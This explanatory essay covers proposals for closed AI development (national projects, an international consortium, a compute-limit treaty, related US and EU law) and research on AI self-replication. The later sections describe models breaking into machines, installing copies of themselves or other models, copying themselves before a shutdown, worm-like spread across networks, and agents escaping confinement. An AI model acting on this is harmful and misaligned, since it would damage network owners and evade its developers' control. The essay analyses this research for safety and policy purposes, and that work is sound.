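These predictions come from unnamed sources, and the companies have ways to adapt. Z.ai has already released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times that size. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can support long training runs. The evidence so far suggests that the lag depends partly on policy.

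The argument also depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's comparison came from a handful of Chinese companies, which may not always be free to publish. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding AI models to its list of controlled exports, and immediately began requiring companies to register certain transfers of the technology abroad. It isn't yet clear what will count as exporting a model. If Beijing decided that posting the weights of China's best models online counted as an export, the public might wait much longer than four to seven months, even if Chinese laboratories stayed just as close behind the leaders in private.

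A developer that keeps its weights closed can still publish them later, once defenders have caught up or the model has proved less dangerous than people feared, but it can't undo publication if somebody then discovers that the model can do something much worse. A company that holds back can't know in advance whether another developer will publish a similar model a few months later. If one does, the restraint may look pointless afterwards, but the company could still have changed its mind in the meantime.

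## What a closed-development regime would require

A company that keeps its weights closed gains only a few months if somebody else publishes a similar model. People who favour closed development have therefore proposed arrangements that bind more than one company. These arrangements differ in who may build advanced AI, who guards it, who inspects the builders, and what happens to everyone outside the arrangement.

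### Companies that close by choice

The least demanding design leaves the decision to each developer, which secures its own model weights and can choose to invite inspectors. This design changes nothing for outsiders.

Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that AI companies will spend too little on security because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from theft or sabotage. For example, if a foreign state hides a back door in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned to secure models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties only to SL2, a level not designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders.

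Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the same problem in *Lock Down the Labs*, from his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). If strict security slows a laboratory's research by 10 per cent, that laboratory may fall behind its competitors. But the country would be better off if all its laboratories accepted the slowdown, because research kept secret, even at 90 per cent of full speed, would not give other countries a lead. A rule binding every domestic laboratory would solve this problem among them, but would not constrain foreign laboratories.

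### A national project under state guard

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and working for the government much as Boeing works for the Defense Department. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would supply what companies can't, including intensive vetting, the threat of prison for leaks and physical protection for data centres. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even if private companies made an all-out effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could get the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

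Democratic allies would join on the model of the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would be offered a deal like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they gave up their own projects, they would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them.

China has little reason to accept this offer, since it would leave the United States in sole control of what Aschenbrenner calls a decisive military technology. He wants the United States to win a race against China rather than reach an agreement with it. The design could make American weights much harder to steal, but it leaves out China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

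Nevo's proposal is less sweeping and doesn't require a merger. The government would spend two or three years developing the tools for SL5, without obliging anyone to use them yet. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. One of these sites could house a model in an emergency, if the model turns out after training to need much better protection. Full-scale centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them. Every three months the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems, using the methods of a hostile state.

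In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combine national AI development with non-proliferation. They want governments to track AI chips, protect model weights and require safeguards in the models, so that terrorists and rogue states can't get dangerous capabilities. The great powers would keep building AI, and the strategy relies on the fear of sabotage by rivals to deter each of them from trying to dominate the others.

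### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member countries would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud companies, which already measure their customers' use, would enforce the ban at first. Later, members would keep a directory of AI chips and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or cheated. *Taking control* (2023) also pairs the consortium with a worldwide cap on computing.

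The institution would work behind military-grade security, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would know only their own part of the work, face prison for disclosing secrets, and agree not to join similar projects after leaving. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe. Members would share the results, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

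Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. It is a poor example because, although the project kept its work from the public, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A consortium would have to admit staff from many countries while keeping its secrets from those countries' intelligence services. The proposal acknowledges this conflict between inclusion and security, and would open the ban to many countries while limiting the most advanced research to a few people.

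### A treaty against building it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's former institute is now called, wants nobody to build superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out how the United States and China could lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it before then. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

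Their draft treaty sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- above 10²⁴, the coalition prohibits them;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring;
- below 10²², anyone may train freely.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under a closed-development regime, nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

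The coalition would locate the world's AI chips and put large groups of them under inspection. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Somebody might cheat with exactly 16. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaching the prohibited size would take

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. Reaching 10²² would take a week.

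Better training methods would make that cheat much more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes F operations to train today would take F / 3ᵗ after t years. At that rate, an ability that now requires 10²⁴ operations would require only 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train such a model without permission, and the 16 hidden chips could do it in a week.

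For this reason the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues dislike the idea but see no alternative, partly because a single invention can exceed the usual rate of progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden work, so inspectors could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

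Countries that refused to join would face export controls and then sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a project using "other means at their disposal", a phrase that doesn't specify how far they would go. Perhaps no member would risk military action against a state with nuclear weapons.

A halt also can't recall models that are already published. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors would have to police inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues say would be much more invasive. The earlier the treaty begins, therefore, the easier it is to enforce.

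| Design | Who may build | Who guards | Who inspects | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary closure | Any company | The company | Anyone the company invites | Nothing |
| National project | The country's merged laboratories, with allies | Government and companies together | The government and legislature | They share benefits if they give up their own projects |
| Consortium | One international institution | The institution | Member states, through cloud companies and chip records | Members ban large training runs; non-members lose access to chips |
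| Treaty | Nobody, above the limit | Monitored facilities hold the chips | The United States, China and coalition inspectors | Export controls, sanctions, then disruption |

### What the designs depend on

A laboratory outside one of these schemes could still publish an equivalent model, so the scheme has to cover every developer able to build one. Finding those developers requires knowing who has the chips. Members must also secure their model weights and ideas, because a thief could pass them to an outsider.

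Somebody also has to supervise what members do with their models internally. A model can attack outside systems while its weights stay in the data centre, or it can help build a more dangerous successor. Finally, members need a common rule for when they may publish, because otherwise the least cautious member decides for all of them.

As of December 2026, none of these conditions fully holds. No agreement binds both American and Chinese developers to keep their weights closed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

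Governments know more about chips, but their records are far from complete. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200, the Nvidia chip involved. In November the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that its agents had suspected of smuggling. Nvidia is beginning to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are, and members of Congress want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One bill they are drawing on, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced chips, as Transformer explains.

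The treaty would initially station inspectors at data centres to check what the chips are doing, because a chip's location doesn't reveal this and Scher and colleagues consider remote checks too immature. They also reject the argument that a regime could monitor new chips and wait for the old ones to become a negligible share of the total, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share.

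Security for weights is improving, but SL5 won't be ready before 2028. Ideas are harder to protect. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful than most that they can be kept secret. He points to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though their staff could ruin the business by talking to a competitor for an hour. He thinks perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the full details of any one breakthrough. But trading firms don't usually have to withstand a foreign intelligence service that has made them its top priority.

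The designs set different rules for publication. Aschenbrenner would allow the release of models a couple of years behind the best. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium verify that each result was safe to share. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only after alignment research (work on making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of success. A fixed delay is the easiest rule to apply, but a two-year delay for American companies would achieve little while Chinese developers publish models four to seven months behind the leaders.

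### What the law asks of developers

Most existing law requires developers to protect their weights and explain how, but doesn't require a level as high as SL5. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, published in 2025. The code commits them to setting a security goal and protecting against outside thieves and insiders, but it exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. Guarding such a model would achieve little, but the exemption also means that each stronger open-weight release can free more closed models from the code's security commitment.

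California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents. Under the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, stealing or tampering with weights is such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Loss of control over a model has a similar condition. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone would therefore not meet the definition, even though a warning would be most useful for containment at that stage.

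New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a proposed federal law, from Lori Trahan's office, lists it with SB 53 and an Illinois law as closely related safety statutes.

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. Any unauthorised access to a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, and so would any loss of control. Large developers would have to publish a plan for securing nonpublic weights and pay for a yearly independent audit.

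The bill comes closer than the state laws to meeting two of the conditions. Transformer reports that larger developers would have to publish quarterly assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which calls for a new risk assessment. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk remained.

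The bill wouldn't create a closed-development regime, because a developer that met its requirements could still publish a model's weights. Its test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply to published weights, because the developer has to judge every future use of something it can never withdraw.

The bill hasn't passed. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. That month's elections gave Democrats a majority in the House, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would have blocked new state requirements on the same subjects. Lau and colleagues report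 that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a more direct control, an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to many countries. It didn't apply to published weights. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. A separate proposal, which Cybersecurity Dive described in June 2026, would have had GAO, Congress's auditing office, examine how well developers protect their weights.

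### What secrecy costs

Closed development makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it, because many groups trying different approaches would probably progress faster. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, although each extra site is another target for theft.

A laboratory can keep its weights secret and still be open about other things. Bostrom made this distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that sharing source code and scientific results could make the AI race so close that the leading developer could not adopt any safety measure that caused delay without falling behind. But he thought that sharing safety methods and goals looked beneficial.

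Safety research can't always be separated from research that makes models more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller, easier-to-understand model. Researchers might develop it for safety, but somebody else could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. The consortium would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries, and outsiders would have to trust its judgement about what to share.

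Closed development also concentrates power. Scher and colleagues think perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence on the present course. Aschenbrenner worries that a chief executive with such a system could overthrow the government. He would rather rely on the courts, the legislature and the tradition that officers refuse illegal orders, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

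Those checks have worked partly because a ruler needs many people to carry out orders. Aschenbrenner himself notes that a chief executive might not need the staff's cooperation for a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president who controlled the same system might not need the generals' cooperation either. Moving control from a company to a state adds legal restraints, but it doesn't restore the need for many people's cooperation.

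The treaty largely avoids this danger because nobody would have a superintelligence to command. But it gives governments new powers to track chips and question researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They propose keeping the powers narrow, with international control and transparency, and argue that an unregulated race carries a greater risk of tyranny.

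Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that concentration creates a different problem, because a single model that everyone depends on becomes a single point of attack. Huang has a financial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, but the consortium design does have this weakness.

The public may also not know what a developer's most capable model is doing. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the research organisation Apollo Research warned that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, where hardly any rules apply. A regime that delays public access lengthens this period of internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the companies write the assessments themselves.

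One proposal is to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI promised to match it, in a year when both companies had paused some of their training. The evaluators could examine a model before the public knew it existed, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also change the terms of their access.

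The FRONTIER Act would make access compulsory for developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifiers found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Because each developer would hire its own verifier, a verifier that wants to keep its client may hesitate to report a risk. The bill tries to limit this by making verifiers disclose their funding and by having GAO report each year on their independence.

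Inspection can also weaken security, because every inspector is another person whom a spy could bribe. A developer can reduce the danger by letting inspectors run the model and read its logs without letting them copy the weights. An international treaty makes this harder, because its inspectors would include people sent by rival governments. American and Chinese companies, for example, would each have to admit inspectors acceptable to the other country's government. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

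## Whether AI systems can copy themselves across networks

Closed-development regimes try to stop people from taking or publishing a model's weights. A model that could copy itself from machine to machine might get out without anyone's help. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tested how much of this current systems can do. Some systems broke into a machine, installed a working AI model on it, and used that model to attack the next machine. The researchers had told them to do this and had made the machines easy to break into.

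### Four stages

A system that spreads in this way has to get through four stages:

1. find a machine that it can reach and that is powerful enough to be useful;
2. gain the right to run code on that machine;
3. get the model running there, with its weights and scaffold;
4. continue from there, so that the new copy can take over another machine.

A system can be good at every stage and still fail more often than it succeeds. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage once it has passed the one before. Its chance of passing all four is

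0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

or 41 per cent. The chance of three such successes in a row, with each copy making the next, is about 7 per cent. Scores on separate skills can therefore make a system look much closer to replicating than it is.

Repeated attempts improve an AI system's chances of copying itself across networks, although it may make the same mistake every time, and a clumsy break-in may alert the owner. A low success rate protects a network only if failure has consequences for the system.

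What the system copies also matters, because a developer can cut off copies of a scaffold that depend on its paid service, but not copies that include the weights. The experiments differ in what was copied, and in some of the best-known results the system installed another model's weights rather than its own.

### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The first widely reported claim came in December 2024 from researchers at Fudan University in China, who tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that over ten trials, the Llama model made a separate working copy of itself in 50 per cent of cases and the Qwen model in 90 per cent.

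The researchers gave each model a scaffold that let it operate the computer and instructed it to replicate. In one scenario, the model had to notice that somebody was about to shut it down, and copy itself before they did. In another, it had to tell its copy to make a further copy. The models worked out their own plans and dealt with obstacles. They often shut down programs that got in the way, and they sometimes restarted the machine to clear a hardware error.

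The same group reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 systems it had tested could copy themselves. One of them, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70 per cent of trials.

Critics objected that the task was little more than copying files. The models started at the third stage because they already had access to the destination, and a short script can copy a folder and start a program. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI had crossed a "red line", but the experiments did show that fairly small models could work out the steps without a script. GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had mostly failed to do this when Kinniment and colleagues gave them related tasks in 2023.

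In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that covers more of the replication process but tests each part separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The models tested were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, but they struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines. The institute stated that passing every component would still not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish.

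The best of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is a lenient measure, since a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten.

AISI later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. But these are scores for separate tasks. A system with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four 13 per cent of the time.

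### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the stages in a single test, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set up two simulated machines on a server with powerful AI chips. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a small website with a single, deliberately planted security flaw. The agent received one instruction, to break into the second machine and install a complete copy of the model and its scaffold, and no further help. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

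The team ran more than 1,000 experiments in all, varying the flaw and the wording of the instruction. These are the results for the first target:

| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies among the other attempts | Weights it installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) | Qwen3.5-122B's |
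| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 | Its own |

The 81 per cent can only be understood alongside the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into the target and installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because its own weights were on servers that it could not reach from the test. GPT-5.4 did the same. The closed models' results therefore measure how well a strong system can break into an easy target and set up another developer's model there, not whether it could get its own weights out, which depends on its developer's security.

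The new machine is also less capable than Claude because it runs Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts. A chain that began with Claude would continue at Qwen's much lower success rate unless Claude, still running on its developer's servers, attacked each new target itself. In that case, the developer could stop it by closing the account.

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Air and colleagues point out that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, with both succeeding a third of the time, but their tasks differed. GPT-5.4 had to install a different model, more than four times as large as Qwen3.6-27B, and did all the work in one session. The Qwen models handed the installation to a second agent, which started with a fresh memory. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20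 to 50 per cent.

The change between generations is harder to attribute to the test setup, because each company's models faced the same test with the same kind of scaffold. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B never finished the test, while its successor of the same size finished 13 per cent of the time.

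Attempts usually failed after the break-in, and much of the difficulty was ordinary system administration. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the attempts it didn't refuse. The second agent went on to find the model's files in only 26 per cent, and got the copy working in 19 per cent.

To test the fourth stage, the researchers took machines that an agent had successfully set up and started new attacks from them. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts on a second target and 6 per cent on a third. If each copy had only one attempt, the chance of a chain of three would be

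0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 = 0.001,

or about one in a thousand.

Qwen3.6-27B nevertheless completed such a chain outside the simulation. The researchers rented four machines from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the agent on the first machine a single instruction. It broke into the second machine, copied its own weights and scaffold there, and passed on the instruction. The copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth, using a different flaw each time. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

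That run shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The researchers also carried out the first stage themselves and arranged for the same name to lead to the next target from each machine. Each target already had a data-centre chip that could run the model.

In some of the simulated runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. A limit on data leaving the first machine would not have slowed these downloads, because copying a model whose weights are already public does not require exfiltration.

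### Spreading through a whole network

Palisade's agents attacked one machine at a time, which the researchers had chosen. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let their system find its own targets on a network. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single AI chip. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, after planting common security flaws in all of them. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

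On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the 33-machine network. Its chains of copies were 5.1 generations long on average and seven at most. The paper also gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8 per cent. This appears to be a mistake, since 23.1 machines are 70 per cent of the network, while dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws identified gives 73.8 per cent.

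The worm's results look much better than Palisade's 6 to 19 per cent for chains of Qwen3.5-122B, partly because Palisade counted single attempts, whereas the worm had a week to retry and many copies working at once. The worm's figures are closer to what a network owner would want to know, but Palisade's make it easier to judge how reliable the underlying model is.

When the worm took over a machine with a suitable chip, it installed the model there. On a weaker machine it installed only the scaffold, which sent its queries to another infected machine that had the model. This lets the worm use devices that cannot run a language model, both to stay in the network and to reach more machines. The average of 20.4 machines includes some without a complete, independent copy.

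The scaffold also made up for many of the small model's weaknesses. Models of this size tend to forget passwords they have found, repeat attacks that have already failed, and lack technical details that larger models know. Guan and colleagues designed the scaffold to divide the work into phases, store what the worm learned, and supply technical information when relevant. Earlier evaluations had dismissed such models as too weak to be a serious threat. A developer who finds that a model can't replicate with a simple scaffold hasn't shown that it can't do so with a better one. Somebody else may build a better scaffold, and if the model's weights are public, the developer can't stop them from using it.

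Administrators stopped Morris's worm in 1988 by fixing the few flaws it relied on. Guan's worm works out an attack for each machine it meets, so fixing one flaw doesn't necessarily stop it. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Software companies issue those warnings so that users will fix their machines, but many users take weeks or months to do so.

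Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no features for hiding itself, left out improvements that might have helped a criminal, and withheld much of the scaffold's design from publication. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that the experiment doesn't test the worm against a security team that is looking for it, and that outsiders can't easily repeat the result. The paper was still under peer review when the team released it.

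### Running on cheap hardware

Palisade and the Toronto team both supplied machines with powerful AI chips. Such machines are expensive, and a system that could run only on them would have fewer places to copy itself. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic therefore looked at household devices, which are far more numerous and often badly secured. On 12 October 2026 they wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that small models may be "months away" from replicating across such devices.

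The evidence comes from separate tests, and no single system did everything. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the hardware ranged from small hobbyist boards and Apple computers to data-centre chips from Google and AMD.

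In another test, the researchers divided Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, among 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, generating a 300-word page takes about 17 minutes.

The third test came closest to replication. Anthropic set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and placed an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, copy files to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

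GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a television box or the imitation devices. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a hundredth of its size. As in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT-5.4, a strong model installed a much weaker one elsewhere. Tom's Hardware points out that no model small enough to fit on the devices can yet complete the sequence.

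Anthropic expects that gap to close by the end of 2026. It based this forecast on how quickly small models had improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimating when a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2. The forecast assumes that models with similar general scores will be about equally good at replication. Palisade's results cast some doubt on that assumption. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were both leading models released in November 2025, but one made working copies in 16 per cent of attempts and the other in none.

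The television boxes would also be slow with a model that matched GLM-5.2. From the speeds it measured, Anthropic estimates that setting up inference on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma 4. A more capable model might waste fewer steps, but it would write at roughly the same rate on the same hardware. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a replicator would be slow, doubling in number over days.

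These results appear to conflict with Palisade's. Anthropic found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer make too many mistakes to complete the whole process, but Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of its attempts. Differences between the tests probably explain this. Palisade's agent had one target, an ordinary server with a large chip, and could divide the work with a second agent. Anthropic's agent had to deal with several machines that imitated a much less convenient kind of device. The Toronto worm also ran on a small model, supported by an elaborate scaffold. Small models can already replicate in favourable conditions, and Anthropic's forecast is about when they will be able to do so in worse ones.

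In September, Dario Amodei warned that AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices) in a year or less, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). His company's experiments fall well short of that. Anthropic says they did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, where the powerful chips are. Since October, no one appears to have published a demonstration of a small model completing the sequence on household devices.

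### How much the weak targets matter

All three recent experiments used machines with deliberate weaknesses. Palisade describes each of its targets as a low-difficulty case with a single flaw and no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the work was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

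Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, was harsher about Anthropic's test. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports his complaints that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He wrote that the "experiment was engineered to succeed" and that even then it had not demonstrated what the headline claimed.

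The critics are right about how to read the percentages. Claude succeeded 81 per cent of the time against an unmonitored machine with one easy flaw, which is little guide to its chances against a well-run company's server. The researchers did most of the first stage and made the second easy, so their results are most informative about the third and fourth.

But an attacker can look for weak machines instead of trying to break into typical ones. Criminals already run botnets of television boxes, smart appliances and security cameras, which many owners never update. An unlocked device is therefore a fairly realistic model of a cheap television box, though not of a bank's server.

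Hardware makes the objection more serious. The easiest devices to break into are mostly too weak to run a capable model, and the owners of machines with expensive AI chips have good reason to protect them. Palisade's targets were both powerful and almost undefended, a combination that may be uncommon outside a test, though none of these experiments measured how common it is. The Toronto worm needs AI chips on only some of the machines it infects, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

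The second stage is also becoming less of an obstacle for the strongest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a working company rather than a practice target. Oliver Sourbut, a RepliBench researcher, uses that attack as an example in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026). He writes that AI systems have now both broken into other organisations' computers and broken out of the environments meant to confine them, but he still treats full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near. The models that are best at hacking have closed weights, while the models that have copied their own weights in these tests are weaker and openly available. No published test has combined the two abilities in a single system.

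An AI system could try to rent computers instead of stealing them. Renting usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, and the models in RepliBench had trouble with identity checks. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes lasting access to servers as one of the main remaining obstacles.

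The same report quotes Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI, who suggested that unauthorised copying might be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. AI companies are set up this way, so a model that works as a programmer at one is already on a network with suitable chips and has permission to run at least some code. Much of the first two stages is done before it starts, and the software for the third is already installed. The main thing it may lack is access to its own weights. For a closed model, the experiments on outside targets may matter less than whether its developer keeps the weights away from the machines where the model works.

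Copies that an AI system made of itself inside the company would be running without permission, and perhaps without the monitoring that the developer applies to authorised copies. They would not have escaped, since the developer could still turn off the machines if it noticed the copies. No public experiment has tested this in a real company's systems.

### Ability and inclination

In all these experiments, people asked for the replication. The Fudan researchers instructed their models to replicate, Palisade told its agents to break in and copy, and the Toronto team built its system to spread. The results are evidence of what a system can do when told to, but not that it would try to spread if given an unrelated job.

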